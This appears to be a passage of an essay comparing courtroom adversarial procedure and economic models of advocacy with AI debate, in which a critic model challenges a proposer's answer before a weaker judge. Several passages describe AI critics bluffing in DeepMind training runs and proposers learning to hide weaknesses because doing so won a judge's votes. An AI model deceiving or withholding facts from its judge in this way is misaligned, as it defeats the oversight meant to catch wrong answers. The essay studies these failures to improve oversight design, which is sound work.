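The concern about state power applies partly to AI debate. A defence lawyer must be able to act independently of the government prosecuting the client. Similarly, a critic is a weak check if the company that built the proposer also built the critic and wants the answer approved. But this is an argument for making the critic independent, which doesn't require it to oppose every answer.

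The arguments about truth could all apply to AI. A judge may settle on a familiar theory too early, or fail to recognise which cases need more argument. Someone committed to one side may search harder, and may have information that the judge lacks. In *Penson*, the U.S. Supreme Court called it a "well-tested principle" that powerful statements on both sides are the best way to discover the truth, but it cited only a remark by Lord Eldon, an English judge who died in 1838, and its own earlier opinions. These citations show that the principle has a long history, but not that it has been tested. Experiments and economic models of legal procedure provide more direct evidence.

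Criminal courts also require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, accepting that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. Convicting an innocent person corresponds to accepting a wrong answer from an AI, so a criminal trial is a better model for training than for an office where rejecting a correct answer is just as bad.

### Hearings with one side missing

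Courts sometimes have to decide after hearing only one side, for example when somebody asks for an emergency order before the other party knows about the case. In ordinary litigation, lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that hurt their clients. But in one-sided hearings, under Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must tell the judge all the material facts they know that the judge needs for an informed decision, including the harmful ones.

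An AI proposer could have a similar duty to report the weaknesses of its own answer. That duty would not expose the enclosing booking if the proposer had overlooked it. It would also be harder to enforce than a lawyer's duty. A lawyer who hides a fact risks losing the right to practise, whereas a proposer trained on a judge's votes may have learned to hide facts because doing so won votes.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears secret government applications for surveillance, and the targets can't attend because they would then know about it. In 2015, Congress told the court to appoint an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judges decide that an appointment isn't appropriate. This outside adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties, but may also explain technology or intelligence methods.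 The adviser is closer to a critic who is free to agree than to an opposing advocate. In *Anders*, the US Supreme Court had rejected that role as inadequate for a convicted person's lawyer. The arrangement also depends on judges recognising which questions are difficult, and if Stewart was right in *Herring*, they will sometimes need argument most when the answer seems obvious.

British law provides something closer to an opponent. Under a 1997 statute, when the government relies on secret evidence to deport someone, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see that evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing. After seeing it, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the person it concerns. If the secret evidence places the person at a meeting in Leeds, the advocate can question the source's reliability but can't ask the person where they were that day. In a 2009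 case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions.

An AI critic can face the same difficulty. If it sees the calendar function but not the booking form's rules, it can't tell whether anyone could make a three-hour booking, even if it is told to argue harder.

### The case against partisan advocates

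Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the adversary system gives truth too little weight. An advocate's job is to win, and in many cases at least one side benefits if the truth stays hidden. The methods that expose a lying witness can also make an honest one look unreliable. Frankel suggested requiring lawyers to disclose important evidence even when they don't plan to use it, and to correct false statements by their clients and witnesses.

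Others had complained about secrecy before him. Time's *Court System Reform a Pressing Problem* quotes the legal scholar John Wigmore mocking a "sporting theory of law", in which requiring one side to show the other its evidence before trial would offend "all sportsmanlike instincts". This secrecy weakens the main argument for having an opponent, who can't test evidence without time to examine it.

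Monroe Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, replied to Frankel that a criminal trial has to protect individuals against the state as well as find the truth. That is a strong reply on behalf of a person facing prison, but it gives no reason to let an AI system conceal evidence. The critics that bluffed in the DeepMind training runs had no client whose rights could justify bluffing. Frankel's criticism therefore applies with more force to AI debate than to the courts he wrote about.

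John Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) offers an alternative that keeps lawyers on both sides. In a German civil case, the judge decides which evidence to examine, questions the witnesses, and chooses any experts. The lawyers suggest witnesses, ask additional questions, and argue about what the evidence means. Langbein thought this avoided some of the worst habits of American litigation, such as coaching witnesses and hiring experts for their opinions. The lawyers still guard against the danger Fuller and Randall described, since each can tell the judge about possibilities the investigation has overlooked.

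Ronald Allen and colleagues replied in 1988 that Langbein's comparison was too general and needed more detail about how German courts work. One worry is that a judge who leads the investigation also decides what is worth investigating, and may treat the lawyers' suggestions as interruptions. Still, Langbein's account shows that a court can have opposing lawyers without letting them control the evidence.

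An AI judge could work the same way, running the calendar function itself and choosing which bookings to try, while the proposer and an opponent suggested tests and commented on the results. Because the judge would run the tests, neither party could win by describing one that never happened. This would suit a judge that can check cases well but struggles to think of them, though it would do little for one that ignores correct suggestions.

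### Where the comparison breaks down

In court, the facts come mostly from witnesses and documents, and the lawyers argue about them. An AI debater often supplies the facts as well as the argument. The defence lawyer in *Herring* could challenge the accuser's story because the accuser had already given sworn accounts. The accuser testified at trial that the man swung the knife once, but in his original complaint he had said "a couple of times". A judge listening to two AI systems may have no such record to check their claims against. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a tool that marked genuine quotations let judges check some claims, and a program that runs a disputed test can do the same.

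Legal advocates also work under threat of punishment. A witness who lies under oath may be prosecuted for perjury, and a lawyer who knowingly presents false evidence can lose the right to practise. Kenton and colleagues' critic faced no separate penalty for lying. Developers could add one, but they would need a way to detect lies, and a judge who could do that reliably would have less need for the debate.

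Some of the benefit that people credit to opposition comes from rules about evidence and time. Judges exclude some misleading material, and Stewart said in *Herring* that they may limit the length and scope of closing speeches. In the DeepMind experiments, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. To show how old the tradition of argument is, Stewart also described English criminal trials of the 16th and 17th centuries as essentially an argument between the prisoner and the Crown's lawyer, when prisoners had hardly any right to have a lawyer, call witnesses or confront their accusers. Few people would now trust a verdict from one of those trials, and a debate between AI systems with no rules of evidence is more like them than like a modern trial.

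The courts' tolerance of unequal lawyers is also a poor guide to how capable an opponent AI debate needs. Under *Cronic*, a trial can meet the constitutional standard even if one side has far more time and experience than the other. The proofs about debate do not allow for such a gap, because even an occasional wrong choice by the opponent can leave the judge checking the wrong step. An opponent good enough to satisfy a court could still miss most of the errors debate is meant to expose.

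Court judges also tend to have legal training comparable to the lawyers', and a higher court can review their decisions. AI debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than both advocates. Trial lawyers do learn what persuades a particular judge, but over a career, with different clients and different facts. A system in training can try thousands of arguments on the same judge and keep whatever works.

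## Who looks for contrary evidence

Fuller and Randall blamed premature conclusions on the way people think. Economists offer a second explanation, which applies even to an investigator with perfect judgement. Looking for evidence takes work, and someone who has found a good argument for one side may lose money by finding an equally good one for the other.

### Why one investigator stops too early

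*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose a town council can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for raising it and, separately, good evidence for lowering it. If the council receives evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it receives evidence for both or neither, it leaves the limit alone.

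Each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The council can recognise good evidence, but it can't write a contract that depends on the evidence or on how hard someone searched, because no outsider could verify either. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*.

An advocate for raising the limit wins a prize only if the council raises it. For that to happen, she has to find evidence and the advocate for lowering it has to find none. If both search, the probability of this is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The prize must be at least 1/0.24, or about 4.2, to make her search worthwhile, and the same minimum applies to the other advocate.

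Now suppose one investigator covers both sides and wins a prize if the council changes the limit in either direction:

| What the investigator does | Cost | Chance of the prize | Average profit, prize of 4.17 | Average profit, prize of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Searches one side | 1 | 40% | 0.67 | 4 |
| Searches both sides | 2 | 48% | 0 | 4 |

With the advocates' prize, the investigator does best by searching one side and stopping. A second search wins the prize if the first one failed, but loses it if the first one succeeded, because the two findings cancel out. Overall, it raises the chance of the prize by only 8 percentage points, so the prize has to reach 1/0.08, or 12.5, before a second search pays for itself. If *K* is the cost of a search and *x* its chance of success, the smallest prizes are

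$$\text{for each advocate: } \frac{K}{x(1-x)} \qquad\qquad \text{for one investigator: } \frac{K}{x(1-2x)}$$

The council pays the two advocates 2 on average, exactly what their searches cost them. It pays the investigator 6 on average for the same work.

Even a prize of 12.5 works only if the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who had already found evidence for raising the limit would stop there, however large the prize, because finding contrary evidence could only lose it. If each search succeeded half the time or more, a second search would never improve the chance of winning, so no prize would be large enough. Paying the investigator when the limit stays unchanged doesn't help either, because they can earn that money by doing nothing.

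### Paying for evidence or accuracy

The council needs two advocates only because it can't pay for anything except the decision. If it could pay 2.5 for each verified finding, that would cover the cost of a search that succeeds 40% of the time. One investigator would then search both sides, at the same average cost as two advocates.

Paying for accuracy also works, though it costs more. Suppose evidence exists on each side 40% of the time, a search always finds any evidence that exists, and the council eventually learns which decision was right. An investigator who searches both sides is always right, compared with 60% of the time for one who searches a single side and 52% for one who does nothing. A reward of about 4.2 for a right decision is enough to make both searches worthwhile, because the second search can find contradicting evidence and prevent a mistake. The council pays that reward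 every time, even though the work costs only 2, because an investigator who did nothing would still earn the reward about half the time.

The prize calculation therefore supports an opposing advocate only where nobody can verify the evidence or the right answer. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' main training runs was rewarded without such verification, based only on the judge's votes.

Employing people who already care about the outcome may be cheaper still. *Partisan Advocates*, in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis to contracts that depend on the information an agent provides. It concludes that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. Someone who wants a lower speed limit presumably needs less pay to look for reasons to support it.

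### Searching at the same time or in turn

The calculation also assumes that all the evidence arrives together. Beniers and colleagues asked what happens if one advocate finds evidence early. Once the council has evidence for lowering the limit, the other advocate can at best keep the limit unchanged. If she earns nothing for that, she gives up, and the council never hears the evidence on her side.

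To keep an advocate searching, the council has to pay her when the limit stays the same as well as when her side wins. Suppose evidence exists on each side 80% of the time, and each attempt finds existing evidence half the time. A first attempt then has a 0.4 chance of success, as before, but a second attempt after a failure has only a one-third chance, because the failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. The council has to pay each advocate 3 when the limit stays the same and 6 when her side wins. Each collects 3 on average for work that costs her 1.6, partly because she is paid when the limit stays the same even if she has found nothing.

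The council can save most of that by having the advocates take turns, since it can set the second advocate's prize after seeing what the first one found. She earns her prize by getting the limit left alone if the first one found evidence, and by winning the opposite change otherwise. In the same example, taking turns cuts each advocate's average profit from 1.4 to 0.2, but doubles the time needed if both sides still make two attempts.

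Beniers and colleagues had in mind government budgets, where a spending ministry first argues for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut the request. Their result is a reason to let an opponent see the case before deciding what to look for, apart from any benefit of hearing the two sides reply to each other.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Nobody has hidden evidence in the cases so far, but sometimes the parties already have it and the judge has to get them to reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information, assuming the information they provide can be verified.

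Suppose a seller has a surveyor's report on a house. A buyer who knows that the report exists and what the seller wants can treat silence as a sign of bad news, so any seller whose report is better than the buyer fears has a reason to show it. This buyer may not need an opposing advocate. A naive buyer who considers only what the seller shows her does need help, and a rival who has a copy of the report and wants the sale to fail will show her what the seller leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for the decision-maker to be knowledgeable or shrewd.

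Competition is not enough by itself, though. If the naive buyer is choosing between two houses on the same flood plain, the sellers compete for her money, but both gain by not mentioning floods.

People seem to be closer to the naive buyer than to the shrewd one. *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people with verifiable information often withheld the unfavourable parts, and their listeners remained too optimistic about what they hadn't heard. This makes an opponent more useful, provided the opponent has the missing information or can find it.

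Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reached a stronger conclusion with an arbitrator who does draw inferences from what the parties fail to prove. He compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposing parties. The adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can decide which side has to prove its case.

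A simplified example shows how the burden of proof helps. A builder and a customer disagree about whether a job was finished on time, and each is equally likely to be right. If the job was on time, the builder can prove it 80% of the time. If it was late, the customer can prove it only 20% of the time. An arbitrator investigating alone discovers the truth 50% of the time, the average of the two rates. She guesses in the remaining cases, so she is right 75% of the time overall.

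When she hears the parties instead, neither has proof in 20% of the cases where the job was on time and 80% of those where it was late, so a lack of proof suggests that the job was late. If she rules against the builder whenever neither side has proof, she makes a mistake only when the builder was on time but can't prove it. This happens in 10% of all cases, so her accuracy rises to 90%.

If each party could prove a true claim 50% of the time, she would learn nothing from a lack of proof and her accuracy would fall back to 75%. The advantage comes from one side having much better information than the other. In a working paper with the same title, Shin (1996) made the related point that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of an arbitrator's own information.

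Shin's argument requires the arbitrator to know which side is better informed and to reason correctly from silence. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that decision-makers in laboratory trials did not reason this way. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed the experiments, reports that when the decisive fact never came out, decision-makers who had directed the investigation themselves were more accurate than those who had heard opposing parties. Decision-makers in the adversarial trials were also more inclined to divide the money equally. An equal split may be a comfortable response to two confident advocates, but it doesn't help when one of them is right.

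### Experiments on who searches and what comes out

Block and Parker's data came from a larger experiment that Block and colleagues published in 2000. In the adversarial version, a referee stayed silent until the end while two parties controlled the investigation and presentation of the facts. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were only witnesses. One party, whom the researchers called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose and knew a fact that discredited his case.

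The better procedure depended on what Mr. Wrong's opponent, Mr. Right, knew. If only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact, the referee's own investigation brought out more information and led to more accurate decisions. If Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both counts. Without a clue to guide their questions, an opponent may be no better placed than the referee to uncover the fact.

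This result is more useful than a finding that one procedure is generally better, because it identifies something people can check before choosing between them. It also limits what a reward can achieve, since a larger prize may make Mr. Right search harder but doesn't show him where to look.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) examined how hard lawyers search for evidence. The researchers controlled how much of the information that participants gathered favoured each side. Participants acting for one side searched hardest when the early facts went against their client. As a result, the evidence presented to the decision-maker made the weaker side's case look stronger than it was.

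That extra search helps if the early facts are misleading, but does harm if they are representative. Suppose three-quarters of all the facts support the customer. If the builder's lawyer works three times as hard as the customer's, the arbitrator may receive an evenly balanced file. Unless she allows for the extra effort, she can get the wrong impression even if every fact in the file is true.

Opposed searchers can also keep searching for too long. In *Information gatekeepers*, two adversaries paid for public evidence to influence a decision-maker. In theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, that person collects less and the other collects more. Laboratory participants behaved much as predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of their choices. But the error rate was 39% for collecting too much evidence and only 8% for collecting too little. Opposition in this setting seems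 to have protected well against stopping early while causing some waste. Neither side could hide what it found, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of concealing evidence, a serious problem with real advocates.

Other researchers studied the decision-maker rather than the search for evidence. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim in 1972 by giving decision-makers a bias before the hearing. Two people then presented the facts in the adversary version, and one person presented them in the inquisitorial version. According to Guerra and colleagues, the bias affected decisions significantly less after the adversary presentation.

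The experiment supports Fuller's argument, but a presentation by one person is a poor imitation of an inquisitorial court, where both sides can still have lawyers. The result shows that dividing a presentation between two people can counteract a prejudice, which is narrower than the claim that courts should leave the investigation to the parties. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška published a critique of the research in 1974.

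Boudreau and McCubbins tested competition between expert witnesses in 2008. Guerra and colleagues report that two competing experts made truthful statements and that jurors made better decisions as a result. This finding and Block and colleagues' results suggest that competition helps most when each side can recognise errors in the other's account.

### What the contest can cost

Advocates choose evidence for its effect on the result, so even two diligent advocates may give the judge a distorted sample. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral one who averages all of it. Suppose five surveyors value a damaged house at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 150 thousand pounds. The owner calls the surveyor who said 150 and the insurer calls the one who said 90. A judge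 who splits the difference arrives at 120, whereas the average of all five is 108. If the house is really worth 100, the outlying valuation of 150 distorts the adversarial result more than the average.

Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither opposing advocates nor a neutral investigator is always better, since the parties know more about their dispute than the investigator does. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014) found a similar trade-off. Advocates work harder than a judge at gathering information, and the judge learns something from what they don't disclose. But if advocates can't communicate what they know to the judge well enough, a judge who investigates alone decides more accurately despite searching less.

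Expert witnesses raise the same difficulty. Kim (2017) argued in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* that a litigant may pay for an expert when a judge would consider it too expensive. With the same amount of expert advice, however, the judge decides more accurately if she appoints the expert herself. An opponent may therefore be the best way to get someone to search for evidence, but a worse way to learn what the search found.

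Parties can also exaggerate. *Adversarial Decision Making* treats a trial as a choice between two interpretations of the same evidence. The further a party moves from the most likely interpretation, the less likely it is to win, but the more it gains if it wins, so an owner might claim 130 instead of 105. If the court can't perfectly tell which interpretation fits better, its decisions are biased compared with those of an inquisitorial court.

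In the worst case, the parties' spending gives the judge no information. Guerra and colleagues modelled a trial in which the side that spends more wins, except that the side in the right has a head start. A larger head start represents a court that gives more weight to the judge's own investigation. With damages of 100 and no head start, the two sides together spend 100 on average, and the side in the right wins half the time. With a head start of 50, they spend 50 on average, and the side in the right wins 62.5% of the time.

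When the group tested the model with people, participants spent less in the more inquisitorial version and careful defendants won more often, as predicted. Participants also settled fewer cases before trial. But the researchers assigned the head start to the party in the right, so the experiment could not show that a judge's investigation would identify that party. Spending in the experiment also raised a party's chance of winning without uncovering any facts. The results are therefore a reason for caution about contests in which effort persuades without informing, but they provide little evidence about contests in which effort turns up evidence.

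### Attacking evidence without a right of reply

An opponent who finds no contrary evidence can still attack the other side's account. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this as a lawyer questioning a witness to suggest that the other side has withheld something. Witnesses in the model can hide evidence but can't forge it. This kind of questioning can also discredit honest witnesses, as Frankel had complained.

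Suppose 100 plaintiffs each present a convincing piece of evidence. Eighty have disclosed everything and deserve to win, but the other 20 have hidden a second piece that would defeat their claim. Without cross-examination, the judge finds for all 100 and makes 20 mistakes.

The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail the questioning. The only limit is that the judge must still regard failure as a good enough reason to reject a claim, so the lawyer can make honest plaintiffs fail until they are half of all those who do. With questions that trip up 18 dishonest plaintiffs and 18 honest ones, the judge still makes 20 mistakes. If the plaintiff's own lawyer can then ask further questions, some witnesses recover. The last row assumes that 14 of the honest ones and 4 of the dishonest ones do:

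| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who lose | Dishonest plaintiffs who win | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cross-examination only | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Cross-examination and reply | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Fluet and Lanzi proved that, for a given body of evidence, cross-examination alone shifts some mistakes from one side to the other without changing the error rate. But it makes the final decisions worse, because people gather less evidence when they expect to lose some cases even with good evidence. A right of reply reduces errors but doesn't fully restore the incentive to gather evidence, so the overall effect depends on whether the reduction in errors outweighs the loss of evidence. Questions from the court can have the same effect as a reply.

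This account fits the DeepMind runs in which a weakened judge believed a bluffing critic until the proposer could answer. The model also explains how an opponent can be skilled, persuasive and often right without making the judge more accurate. It describes a lawyer who has no reason to spare an honest witness and whose questions therefore reveal only as much as helps the defendant.

### Assigned and sincere opponents

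In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an advocate's beliefs don't matter, because the council responds only to evidence. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the judge may behave differently. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts.

The disagreement gives the adviser two reasons to search for evidence, even without a prize. She expects the evidence to prove her right and change the decision-maker's mind. She also wants to avoid coming back with nothing, since the decision-maker may suspect her of hiding something. But an adviser who disagrees more also discloses less of what she finds, because some of it would push the decision-maker further from what she believes is correct. Che and Kartik concluded that a decision-maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees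 to some extent.

Organisations often appoint a devil's advocate, who has to criticise a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete rival plan. So an assigned critic can be useful, and may not have to defend a particular alternative. However, the comparison was with an unchallenged expert, which is close to comparing debate with consultancy.

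In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who actually held the minority view. People who heard sincere dissenters came up with more and better ideas. The researchers tried several kinds of devil's advocate, including one who really believed the position she had been asked to argue, and none did as well. Being told that a speaker is playing a role seems to let listeners discount the argument, even when the speaker believes it. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

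These experiments measured the thoughts and proposals that dissent provoked on problems with no single right answer, so they don't show that people who hear a sincere dissenter make fewer mistakes. A devil's advocate with a document that disproves the plan presumably helps as much as a sincere opponent with the same document. Sincerity should matter more when the opponent has no decisive fact and the listeners have to reconsider the question themselves.

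Groups usually choose to read more material that supports their favourite option than material that opposes it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured this bias in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone initially preferred the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also had to use a devil's advocate procedure. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the procedure did, partly because the groups with a dissenter were less confident that they were right.
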